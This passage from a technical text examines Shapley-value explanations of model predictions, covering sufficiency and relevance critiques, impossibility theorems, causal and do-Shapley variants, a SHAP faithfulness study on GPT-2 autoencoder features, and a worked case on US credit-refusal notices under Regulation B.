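5. Test the final set on new references.

For twenty features and a starting list of three, this takes at most 38 checks before the final test. With 500 references per check, that is 19,000 model runs.

For the earlier approved applicant with collateral and no fraud flag, collateral got 94% of the credit, but fixing it alone preserves the approval only 90% of the time. To reach a target of 95%, the analyst also has to fix the clean fraud record, which got 6% of the credit, and the approval is then preserved 100% of the time. Fixing only the fraud record would lower that to 10%, so the repaired explanation names both features.

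Step 4 matters when the Shapley ranking starts with the wrong feature. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with two yes-or-no features that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is 1. If x₁ is 0, it outputs 1.5 when x₂ is 1 and −0.5 when x₂ is 0. For the case (1, 1), with all combinations equally likely, the value function is 0.75 with no feature kept, 1 with x₁, 1.25 with x₂ and 1 with both. Adding x₁ first changes the value by 0.25, and adding it second changes it by −0.25, so its Shapley value is zero. x₂ has a Shapley value of 0.25, the whole difference between keeping no feature and keeping both.

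This explanation is perfectly sparse, but the feature it names, x₂, does not fix the output. Holding x₂ constant keeps the output at 1 only half the time. Holding x₁ constant as well always keeps the output at 1, and this remains true when x₂ is allowed to vary again, so the procedure ends with feature 1 alone.

### Zero credit for a feature that matters

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that an attribution should be zero for irrelevant features and non-zero for relevant ones. Their lending rule shows that Shapley values can fail both conditions. The table below shows the calculation of one attribution for each applicant, using the Shapley weights for three features and the approval rates from the table above.

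| Attribution | Features already kept | Weight | Approval rate before and after | Weighted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's customer status | none | 1/3 | 50% → 50% | 0 |
| | record | 1/6 | 75% → 100% | +1/24 |
| | collateral | 1/6 | 75% → 50% | −1/24 |
| | record and collateral | 1/3 | 100% → 100% | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **0** |
| B's collateral | none | 1/3 | 50% → 75% | +1/12 |
| | status | 1/6 | 50% → 50% | 0 |
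| | record | 1/6 | 25% → 50% | +1/24 |
| | status and record | 1/3 | 0% → 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **+1/8** |

A's attributions are 0 for customer status, 3/8 for record and 1/8 for collateral. Status gets 0 although status and record together guarantee the approval. B's attributions are −1/4 for status, −3/8 for record and 1/8 for collateral. Collateral gets 1/8 although it appears in no abductive explanation of the refusal. Each applicant's attributions add up to the prediction gap, so the conflict is not a calculation error.

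Such conflicts can also occur with more than three features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for Boolean functions of any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous model, whose output changes at a limited rate, in which the only relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero. These constructed examples show that the conflict is possible, but not how often a bank's trained model would produce it.

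The mean absolute change, which earlier revealed zeros caused by cancellation, also helps here. In the two-feature model, it is 0.375 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2, so it ranks feature 1, which fixes the output, above feature 2. But B's collateral would still get a nonzero value, because collateral changes the lender's decision for new customers.

### Credit and relevance as different questions

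One reply to the critique is that Shapley credit and logical relevance measure different things. B's collateral makes this plausible. The lender ignores it as long as B is an existing customer with a poor record, but it would get the loan approved if B were a new customer. The Shapley value averages over both situations, so a positive attribution is correct in the sense that having collateral raises the approval rate in this population. Abductive explanations include only what is needed to guarantee B's actual refusal.

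*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers this objection and answers that a feature can be decisive for a prediction and still get a Shapley value of zero. The largest value can go to a feature that appears in no abductive explanation and need not be changed to flip the prediction. The paper also quotes Strumbelj and Kononenko, who promoted Shapley explanations in 2010 by claiming that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

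This answer refutes that claim if "influence on the prediction" means what a refused applicant would take it to mean. It doesn't show that Shapley values measure credit incorrectly, because the formula guarantees zero only for a feature that never changes the value function. The bank can still report that collateral counted in B's favour relative to the population, but it cannot conclude from A's attributions that customer status played no part in guaranteeing the approval.

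### Changing the value function

The critics propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the value function. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that this would help, because any corrected score would be hard to compute even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. They and Létoffé nevertheless proposed such a score in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual value function, not to Shapley values as such.

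The new v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only when adding it to S completes a guarantee. In the lending rule, A's record gets 2/3, and status and collateral get 1/6 each. B's status and record get 1/2 each, and collateral gets zero. In the two-feature model, feature 1 gets all the credit. A feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, so the conflict disappears.

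After this change, the scores always add up to 1, so the bank can no longer use them to see how many points a feature added or whether it helped. A set of features that keeps the decision the same in 99.9% of cases counts no more than one that does so in 1%. The scores also don't distinguish a decision that depends on both features from one that either feature guarantees. For the lender who requires collateral and no fraud flag, each feature gets 1/2 when an applicant meets both conditions and is approved, and also when an applicant fails both and is refused, even though failing either one is enough for refusal. A customer who wants to know which features settle the decision needs to see the sets themselves.

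The new scores also take a lot of computation. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of similar measures for database queries, suggests other Shapley-type measures that might correct the problem, but points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, so no measure that respects relevance can be computed efficiently in general. The critics' program, nuSHAP, therefore samples random orders of features and, for complex models, checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs.

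Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average agreement was 0.84 for the iris flower data, 0.37 for the Adult income data and 0 for handwritten digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for the iris result. We would also expect low agreement if the two programs compute different quantities, so it doesn't show that either ranking is wrong.

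### What an attribution cannot reveal about nearby changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study changing a feature instead of holding it fixed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which PNAS published in 2024, they ask whether an attribution reveals how the model responds when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, someone might want to know whether the output rises or stays level as income varies within 5,000 of its actual value.

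Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the prediction gap. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's function and the distribution of that feature's values. Marginal Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a line from a reference to the case. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but don't prove one.

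The set of possible models must include models that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU neural networks, which combine straight-line pieces, easily meet this condition. Some references must also lie outside the interval.

Under these assumptions, no rule based on the attributions alone can reliably tell the two behaviours apart. For any such rule, the worst success rate over models with the first behaviour and the worst over models with the second add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

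A one-feature version of the construction shows why. Suppose the case is at 0, the references are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and the question concerns values within 0.5 of the case.

- The first model outputs 0 from −1 to 0.5.
- The second outputs x from −0.5 to 0.5, and stays at −0.5 below that range.
- Beyond 0.5, both models fall by 16 for each unit increase in x.

Both models predict 0 for the case and have a mean prediction of −1 over the references, so both attributions are 1. One model is flat near the case and the other rises there, but the steep section beyond 0.5 determines the attribution. Changing that section's slope could give both models any other attribution.

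The theorem does not formally cover a scoring model made of decision trees, because such a model has no sloping pieces. But it is little safer, because a jump in its output outside the interval could adjust the mean prediction in the same way.

### Whether nearby references avoid the problem

The theorem can still apply when references are weighted by closeness. If each reference has one fixed weight, a neighbourhood Shapley value is a marginal Shapley value for a different reference distribution, and the theorem covers any distribution with some weight outside the interval. The bell-shaped weights never reach zero, so the theorem applies if even one reference lies outside the interval. If the weights instead vary by feature set, the theorem does not apply as stated, because a feature the model ignores can get credit even when the model is a sum of separate functions.

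The counterexamples do become more extreme when the references are nearby. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the two models in the example would have to fall by about 140,000 per unit instead of 16 beyond 0.5 to get an attribution of 1. An analyst who can rule out such steep changes has a reason to trust nearby references more. The theorem does not apply if every reference lies inside the interval.

But the attribution can still be uninformative, because the effects of a straight slope can cancel, as before. If the steep sections are made level, the first model outputs 0 everywhere and the second levels off at 0.5. Both attributions are then zero at every bandwidth, even if the analyst discards all references outside the interval.

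The theorem is also a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues looked at average performance. In one family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the attribution's sign differs from the slope's more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of shifting a feature by up to 10% of its range. Population-wide SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

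For the bank, this is stronger evidence than the theorem, because these networks were trained on real data. The experiments did not include neighbourhood Shapley values, so they don't show how much using closer references would help. The metamorphic tests on house prices showed that performance isn't always near random.

### Asking the model directly

A single run at x = 0.4 would distinguish the two models in the example, since the flat one outputs 0 and the rising one outputs 0.4. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it.

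The number of runs this takes depends on how abruptly the output can change. Suppose the score moves by at most 1 point per 1,000 of income, and the bank asks whether raising an applicant's income by up to 20,000 could change the score by 2 points. Seven runs are enough, at increases of 3,000, 6,000 and so on up to 18,000, and then 20,000. Every income in the range is within 1,500 of a tested one, so if all seven scores equal the original, the score can't differ from it by more than 1.5 points anywhere in the range.

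Bilodeau and colleagues analyse random values instead of evenly spaced ones. For n runs, they give the chance of missing a change of size ε as (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, where δ is the width of the interval and L is the fastest rate of change. This understates the chance of a miss if the change is largest at the end of the interval, where only half as many values reveal it. The formula should then omit the factor of 2, and the income question needs 29 random runs instead of 14 to reduce the chance of a miss below 5%.

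For a model made of trees, the bank doesn't have to assume a maximum rate. With the other features fixed, the score can change only at the income thresholds in the trees, so one run between each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives the complete answer.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. In an example with ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, if the output can change no faster than the inputs. The bank's claim that three features determine a score allows the other seventeen to vary, so searching for every possible exception is infeasible without a solver. Random replacements can still support the weaker claim that exceptions are rare in a stated population.

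## What a sparse explanation does and does not say about causes

Changing a model's inputs and recording its output can show what causes a prediction, but not what causes the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a hospital's model predicts a long recovery for a patient mainly because nurses have visited the patient often. Entering fewer visits would shorten the predicted recovery, but keeping the nurses away wouldn't help the patient recover sooner. A bar chart of the explanation looks the same whether a reader takes the nurse visits as a cause of the prediction or of the long recovery.

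### Changing an input versus observing it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal replacement answers the question about the model. They distinguish a person's true features from the values someone enters into the program. These are usually the same, but an analyst can enter an income of 50,000 for someone who earns 30,000. This is an intervention in Judea Pearl's theory of causality, because it sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what normally determines it. Pearl writes this as do(X = x).

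Changing one input of a program leaves the other inputs as they were. The average output after setting the inputs in S is therefore

E[output | do(inputs in S = actual values)] = E[f(actual values for S, population values for the rest)]

The right-hand side is the value function of the marginal Shapley value. The equation holds regardless of how age, income and savings are causally related in real life, because it concerns only what the program does with the numbers it receives.

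Conditional replacement instead gives the output we should expect after learning the values of the features in S. Learning that someone is nineteen changes the employment history we expect them to have, but entering "19" into the program doesn't change the employment history entered there.

In the original SHAP paper, Lundberg and Lee defined the value function by conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity, and that it is a mistake to try to improve on it by estimating the conditional version better. In their experiments with linear models, they took each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the correct attribution. For a linear model, this is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the experiments could hardly have favoured the conditional one and don't provide independent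 support for the argument.

The main argument for conditional replacement is that it avoids the unrealistic inputs that marginal replacement can create. An intervention on the inputs may be well defined but of no interest if nobody will ever submit the resulting input. Conditional replacement also suits someone who has read only half of an application form and wants to guess the score.

Janzing and colleagues seem to be right when the claim is about what causes the model's output. A conditional attribution can be large for a feature that never affects the output, such as x in the earlier model that outputs y², and using realistic inputs doesn't change that. The realism objection is still a good reason to limit the interventions considered, for instance by drawing references from similar cases.

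### One prediction with three explanations

Marginal replacement does not account for one feature causing another. Suppose A causes B, with B = A + noise, and both average zero. The model outputs B and does not use A. For a case with A = 1 and B = 1, the prediction gap is 1.

| Features kept | Average output if we change the program's inputs | Average output if we change the features in the world |
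|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where A alone is kept. Entering A = 1 into the program leaves the value entered for B unchanged, but setting A to 1 in the world raises B to 1 on average.

The marginal Shapley values come from the first column. A adds nothing in either order, so A gets 0 and B gets 1.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) uses the second column instead. A and B each add 1 if they come first and 0 if they come second, so each gets ½.

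Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. The only such order here is A then B, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.

Two of these explanations each credit a single feature, but not the same one, even though both are based on the same model and data. The marginal explanation credits B because the model uses only B. The asymmetric one credits A because B has exactly the value we would expect given A. The asymmetric explanation is sparse only because the noise happens to be zero in this case. If B were 3 instead of 1, the marginal values for A and B would be 0 and 3, the causal values 0.5 and 2.5, and the asymmetric values 1 and 2.

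Heskes and colleagues use bicycle rentals to argue against the marginal version. Season affects temperature, and a model predicts rentals from temperature alone. An autumn day and a winter day are both 13 °C. To put numbers on their example, suppose the average temperature is 12 °C over the year, 15 °C in autumn and 5 °C in winter, and that the model adds 10 rentals per degree.

| Day at 13 °C | Feature | Marginal | Causal | Asymmetric |
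|---|---|---|---|---|
| autumn | season | 0 | +15 | +30 |
| autumn | temperature | +10 | −5 | −20 |
| winter | season | 0 | −35 | −70 |
| winter | temperature | +10 | +45 | +80 |

The marginal explanation is the same for both days. Heskes and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because 13 °C is cool for autumn and warm for winter, and people judge an event against what is normal in its context. They also object that marginal values ignore root causes, such as genetic markers, that act only through other features. These are good reasons to want a different explanation, but they don't show that the marginal one is wrong, because the model makes the same prediction on both days for the same reason.

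The choice also changes what a zero means. If the program doesn't use an applicant's ethnicity, an auditor would expect ethnicity to have a marginal value of zero. But if ethnicity affects where people live and the program uses the postcode, the causal value can be far from zero. Heskes and colleagues therefore split each causal value into two parts. The direct part is the change in the score when the feature is set and the absent features keep their distribution. The indirect part is the change that results when the absent features respond to that setting. In the example with A and B, A's ½ is entirely indirect and B's ½ is entirely direct. An unused feature always has a direct part of zero, so reporting the parts separately shows both whether the program uses ethnicity and whether ethnicity influences the score through other features.

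### When the direction of the arrow changes

We may not be able to tell from the data alone whether A causes B. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that could produce the same relationship between A and B, again with a model that uses only B. In the table below, each pair gives the Shapley values for A and B when both features equal 1. The asymmetric column uses conditional replacement, as Frye and colleagues do.

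| Relation between A and B | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| B causes A | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| something else causes both | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| each causes the other | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Marginal and conditional values are the same in every row, so neither can show how the features affect each other. The causal values give A credit only when changing A would change B, but the asymmetric values give A half the credit even when a third variable causes both and changing A would not affect B. For example, a genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea. If a model predicts hours of sleep from apnoea alone and there is no other link between the two conditions, losing weight would not change the prediction.

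Another weakness of asymmetric values is that they can make an explanation sparse just because the analyst assumed a causal order. Take a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1, with all four combinations equally common. For a prediction of 1, each feature gets an ordinary Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst declares that feature 1 comes before feature 2 in the causal order, the asymmetric values are 0 and ½, even if feature 1 has no effect on feature 2. An analyst who reports asymmetric values should show the assumed order beside them and check whether the list of features is still short without it.

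### A stand-in for the real cause

In the hospital example, suppose each unit of illness severity above the average adds 2 days to a patient's recovery. Nurses visit sicker patients more often, so the number of visits, also measured from its average, equals severity plus noise. The hospital doesn't record severity, and its model predicts recovery from visits alone. If severity and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, the best prediction is 1 extra day for each extra visit. For a patient with a severity of 1 and 2 extra visits, the model correctly predicts 2 extra days.

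| Question | Credit to severity | Credit to visits |
|---|---|---|
| What changes the prediction if someone edits the model's inputs? | none (not an input) | 2 |
| What changes the prediction if something changes in the world? | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| What changes the recovery? | 2 | 0 |

The first row is the marginal explanation. It is perfectly sparse and would pass any test that changes the inputs or holds them fixed. The hospital can use it to check what the model responds to, but not to decide how to help the patient, because visits are only a proxy for severity.

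The second row gives the causal Shapley values of the prediction, with severity included among the features. These values don't solve the problem, because they still explain the prediction, and fewer visits would lower the prediction.

The third row explains the recovery itself. It uses the do-Shapley value, whose value function is the expected outcome when an intervention sets the features in S to their actual values. A causal Shapley value is calculated the same way, but with the model's output in place of the outcome. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two uses in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* and prove that a feature with no causal path to the outcome, such as visits here, gets a do-Shapley value of zero.

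Even a correct explanation covers only part of one patient's outcome. Do-Shapley values add up to the expected outcome for people with these feature values minus the average outcome. Suppose the average recovery takes 10 days, the expected recovery for this patient is 12, and the actual one takes 15. The features' values then add up to 2 days, which leaves 3 days unexplained. Parafita and colleagues show that the chart can include these 3 days as a bar for noise, if the noise simply adds to the outcome and no hidden variable affects both the outcome and a feature. Showing that bar seems wise, since it would be the longest one for this patient.

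### A probe in place of a language model

A recent study of a language model involves a similar substitution. Researchers often analyse language models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. Each pattern is called a feature. One feature might be active mainly on words of praise.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP can find the features that affect the model's behaviour. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. The experiment had four steps:

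1. Run GPT-2 on sentences from film reviews and record the features active at the last token of each sentence.
2. Train a logistic regression, known as a probe, to predict from these features whether the sentence is positive.
3. Explain the probe's output with SHAP and average each feature's signed attribution over 2,000 sentences.
4. Increase one feature at a time inside GPT-2, and measure how much its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.

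They did this for 116 features that the probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. The rank correlation between attribution size and effect size was 0.26, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The correlation between the signed attribution and the signed effect was −0.05. The averaged attributions therefore weakly indicated which features mattered, but gave almost no indication of whether those features made the next word more positive or more negative. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network gave similar results.

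One likely reason is that SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review without influencing GPT-2's next word, just as nurse visits can predict recovery without affecting it. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured GPT-2's own output because people who explain such features usually want to understand the language model.

Averaging the attributions across sentences probably also contributed to the near-zero directional correlation. For a logistic probe, each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in 100 reference sentences. The 2,000 explained sentences come from the same dataset as the references, so these differences should nearly cancel out when averaged, and the sign of what remains depends largely on chance. The correlation would therefore be expected to be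 near zero however good the explanations of individual sentences were. The probe's weights, which don't have this problem, had a directional correlation of 0.41.

The results for individual sentences support this interpretation. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched features off in 100 sentences, considering only active features. The directional correlation was 0.14 for the sentence's own attributions and −0.31 for the averaged ones. A correlation of 0.14 is still too weak to determine which way a particular feature pushes the model.

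In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a short clause with an emotional word to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from others. After an addition, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. After a deletion, it did so only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If so, a short list of attributions may be a poor guide to the effect of something missing from a text.

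These results come from one small model, one layer and one task. The correlation of 0.26 is also less certain than its statistical significance suggests. When the researchers repeated the analysis with ten random samples of 20 features, the average was again 0.26, but no single result remained significant after correction across all the samples. A modest correlation is hard to detect with only 20 features per sample, so the repeat analysis does not settle whether the correlation is real.

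### Similar cases are a selected group

Neighbourhood Shapley values also risk misleading readers because an attribution can change sign even when a feature has the same effect on everyone. Suppose a pay model adds 1 point for each year of experience. Of the staff, 90% have no experience and 10% have five years, and the employee being explained has four. The staff average is half a year, so experience gets +3.5 points when the employee is compared with all staff. With a bandwidth of one year, practically all the weight is on people with five years, so experience gets −1, even though another year would still raise the employee's score by 1 point.

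Selecting similar cases can also create a false relationship in the data. Suppose tutoring adds 10 points to every student's final exam and good prior knowledge adds 30. Half the students have tutoring and half have good prior knowledge, independently of each other. A student's grade in a mock exam is 2 with both advantages, 1 with only one and 0 with neither.

Among all students, those with tutoring score 10 points higher on average. Among students with a mock grade of 1, every tutored student lacks prior knowledge and every untutored student has it. The tutored students score 10 points in the final exam and the others score 30, so tutoring seems to lower the score by 20 points. This selection bias arises because tutoring and prior knowledge both affect the mock grade. The two are unrelated among all students, but selecting students by that grade makes them negatively correlated.

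The effect on the attributions depends on what the model has learned. If it has learned the true formula, tutoring gets +5 for a tutored student compared with others who have a mock grade of 1, because the composites combine tutoring with both levels of prior knowledge. But if the school never recorded prior knowledge, a model can still predict every final score exactly with the formula 30 × mock grade − 20 × tutoring. Tutoring then gets −10, whether the references are similar students or all students. That value describes the model correctly, but parents who acted on it would cancel lessons that work.

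A local correlation is not an independent check on a local attribution, because the same selection affects both. In the tutoring example, the negative correlation among similar students would seem to confirm the negative attribution. The negative attribution of temperature among similar days in the bicycle data is therefore not evidence that heat keeps cyclists at home. The hottest days might fall in the holidays, when fewer people commute. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues write that a larger lower-status population can even increase a home's value in areas like the one they explain in the Boston house price data. The weak local correlation behind this causal claim cannot support it.

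A fair causal comparison needs cases that are alike in whatever influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. It should generally not match them on the consequences of the suspected cause. Neighbourhood SHAP measures distance over all the features, so it also matches students on consequences such as their mock grades. An analyst could leave these features out of the distance, but would first have to know which features are consequences.

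### What would support a causal claim

One way to support a causal claim from existing data is to state a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Parafita and colleagues use the example of salaries, where age influences both education and pay. Suppose a company's staff are half young and half older. Young people earn 40,000 with a degree and 30,000 without, and older people earn 60,000 and 50,000. If 80% of the graduates are young and 80% of the non-graduates are older, graduates earn 44,000 on average and non-graduates 46,000, so a degree seems to lower pay even though it adds 10,000 at either age.

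The graph justifies a correction, which averages over the ages of all staff instead of the ages of the graduates:

E[salary | do(degree)] = Σ P(age) × E[salary | degree, age]

This gives 50,000 with a degree and 40,000 without. An effect is called identifiable if it can be calculated from the graph and the recorded data. But the formula assumes that age is the only variable that influences both education and pay. If having wealthy parents improves both and nobody recorded the parents' wealth, the result will be wrong and the calculation will not reveal the error.

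The data must also contain every relevant combination. If no young employee has a degree, only an additional assumption can provide the missing salary.

Do-Shapley values require one such effect for each set of features, and earlier methods needed a separate formula for each. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single model of the whole graph, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and random noise. To calculate v(S), they fix the features in S, let the model generate the other variables in causal order, and average the outcome. In tests on artificial data, models that fitted the data better generally gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a simple linear model did poorly. However, all the models had the correct graph, and Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to mistakes in the graph.

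In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) give a faster way to compute do-Shapley values and an easier way to check whether they are identifiable. They prove that the values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable. With twenty features, an analyst can therefore run 20 checks before any training, rather than risk discovering halfway through that the effect of setting one of a million feature sets is not identifiable.

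The faster calculation is possible because many interventions are redundant. If A affects the outcome only through B, setting both has the same effect as setting B alone. In a chain of twenty features, each affecting only the next, there are 21 different values to calculate instead of about a million. The calculation is no faster if every feature affects the outcome directly. This is usually the case when the outcome is a model's prediction, because every input the model uses affects the prediction directly. A speedup is therefore more likely when the analyst wants to explain an outcome in the world.

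Witter and colleagues had no true causal graphs for the real datasets on which they tested the method, so they learned each graph from the data with a search algorithm and treated it as correct. Their near-zero errors show that the arithmetic is accurate, but not that the attributions describe real causes. When the data fitted either direction of an arrow, the program had to choose one. In the example with A and B, reversing the arrow changes A's causal value from ½ to 0. An analyst who relies on a learned graph should recalculate the attributions with each uncertain arrow reversed and report only those that hardly change.

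An experiment avoids many of these assumptions. The hospital could vary the number of routine visits at random, as far as patients' safety allows, and compare recovery times. Random assignment breaks the link between visits and severity, so a difference beyond chance would show that visits affect recovery. In the example, the hospital would find no such difference. Splitting the credit among three features by experiment takes eight groups of patients, one for each set of features, but the hospital rarely needs that split. To decide whether to make one change, it only needs a trial of that change. The result is an average over the patients in the trial, so it can guide a policy on visits but can't show what delayed a particular patient's recovery.

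## A worked case: the main reasons for refusing credit

A lender in the United States that refuses a credit application must tell the applicant the main reasons or explain how to request them. This duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. Shanklin and colleagues say the duty is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants learn where they fell short or notice an error in their records.

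### What the notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, officially interprets the regulation's notice rules in *Comment for 1002.9*. It says the lender must disclose the "principal reasons" for the refusal. The rules set no number, but the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can state a reason as just "length of residence", without explaining how or why that factor counted against the applicant.

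The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. A notice based on conditional Shapley values could name a factor the system never scored, and KernelSHAP's default limit of ten features could drop a principal reason.

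Some refusals don't need attributions. If a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. Another law requires a list of the key factors behind a credit score, but that list does not replace the lender's own reasons.

The CFPB doesn't prescribe a method for selecting reasons, but it gives two examples. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where the applicant fell furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

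For a scorecard that only adds up points, these comparisons give exactly the marginal Shapley values, apart from the sign. The two examples differ only in the reference distribution. The first resembles a neighbourhood method, but it selects references close to the passing score rather than close to the applicant.

A 2026 revision of Regulation B left these rules in place. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency's overview of the regulation, still lists notices of refusal among the topics covered. CFPB issued the revision on 22 April, and GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, gives its effective date as 21 July. The revision removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose lending programmes. A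 lawsuit against the revision was still under way in late August, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter.

The CFPB also published guidance in 2022 and 2023 on applying the notice duty to complex algorithms, but withdrew it in 2025. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal did not affect the statute or the official interpretation. States can add their own duties. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers the data used to refuse a loan, and let them correct mistakes.

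### The Wells Fargo procedure

Points on a scorecard are easy to compare with an average, but a neural network has no separate points for each factor. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) propose a procedure for such models in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. The researchers worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure.

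1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Combine strongly correlated features into groups, such as all the measures of late payment.
3. Run the model on the composites for every set of groups, and calculate each group's single-reference Shapley value.
4. Name the groups with the largest values.

The procedure normally explains the log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Five groups require only 32 model runs, so the procedure doesn't need to sample feature sets. Twenty ungrouped features would take about a million runs per applicant, which Nair and colleagues consider feasible. Their general formula omits the −1 from the Shapley weight, the same misprint as in the preprint on neighbourhood values, but the attributions in their example add up to the gap, so they evidently used the correct weight.

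For a linear model, each feature simply gets its coefficient times its distance from the reference. If the model also contains a product of two features, b × x₁ × x₂, the first feature's share of that term is

b × (difference in x₁) × (average of the two x₂ values)

and the second feature's share is the same with the roles reversed. Suppose b is 0.5, the applicant is at (2, 1.5) and the reference at (1.6, 0.2). The term rises by 1.34, of which feature 1 gets 0.17 and feature 2 gets 1.17. Feature 2 gets most of it because that is where the two people differ most.

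Grouping makes correlated features change together, which avoids many impossible composites. It also changes the explanation. In the case study by Nair and colleagues, one applicant had several late-payment problems and a short credit history. Without grouping, three of the four largest attributions were different measures of late payment. With grouping, late payments got 4.48 and credit age 1.79, so two reasons covered the same problems as the previous four. The attribution for credit age rose from 1.57, even though it was not grouped with any other feature.

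The bank therefore can't get group values by adding up ordinary SHAP output. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) also notes that a large group value doesn't identify which member to name. For example, a group for revolving credit (mainly card debt) could count against an applicant because of high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, and an applicant looking for an error needs to know which.

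Nair and colleagues recommend forcing the model to be monotone where experts expect it, for instance so that more late payments never lower the predicted risk. An applicant with more late payments than the reference then can't get a negative attribution for them. In their case study, the constrained neural network ranked defaulters above non-defaulters slightly more reliably on test data than the unconstrained one (an AUC of 0.797 against 0.787). But the 50,000 customers were simulated, and the researchers did not test whether applicants understood the reasons.

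### Which choices the setting supports

Shanklin and colleagues examine two of the procedure's choices, the reference and the division of joint effects. They conclude that the purpose of the notice supports a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know where they fell short of the standard. One of CFPB's examples also uses applicants who barely passed. The law doesn't require this choice, however, because CFPB also accepts the all-applicant average.

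The procedure allows a reference near the refusal threshold, but the case study uses the 75th percentile of each feature, which gives a predicted default probability of 1.6%. The refusal threshold is 25%, and one refused applicant has a predicted probability of 29.4%. In log-odds, this applicant is 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the threshold. About 93% of the gap that the explanation divides up is therefore the difference between a very safe customer and a barely acceptable one.

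This can mislead the applicant. Credit age received 59% of the attribution and enquiries in the past year received 31%. But the attribution for enquiries was 1.01, more than four times the excess of 0.22, so having no recent enquiries would probably have been enough for approval.

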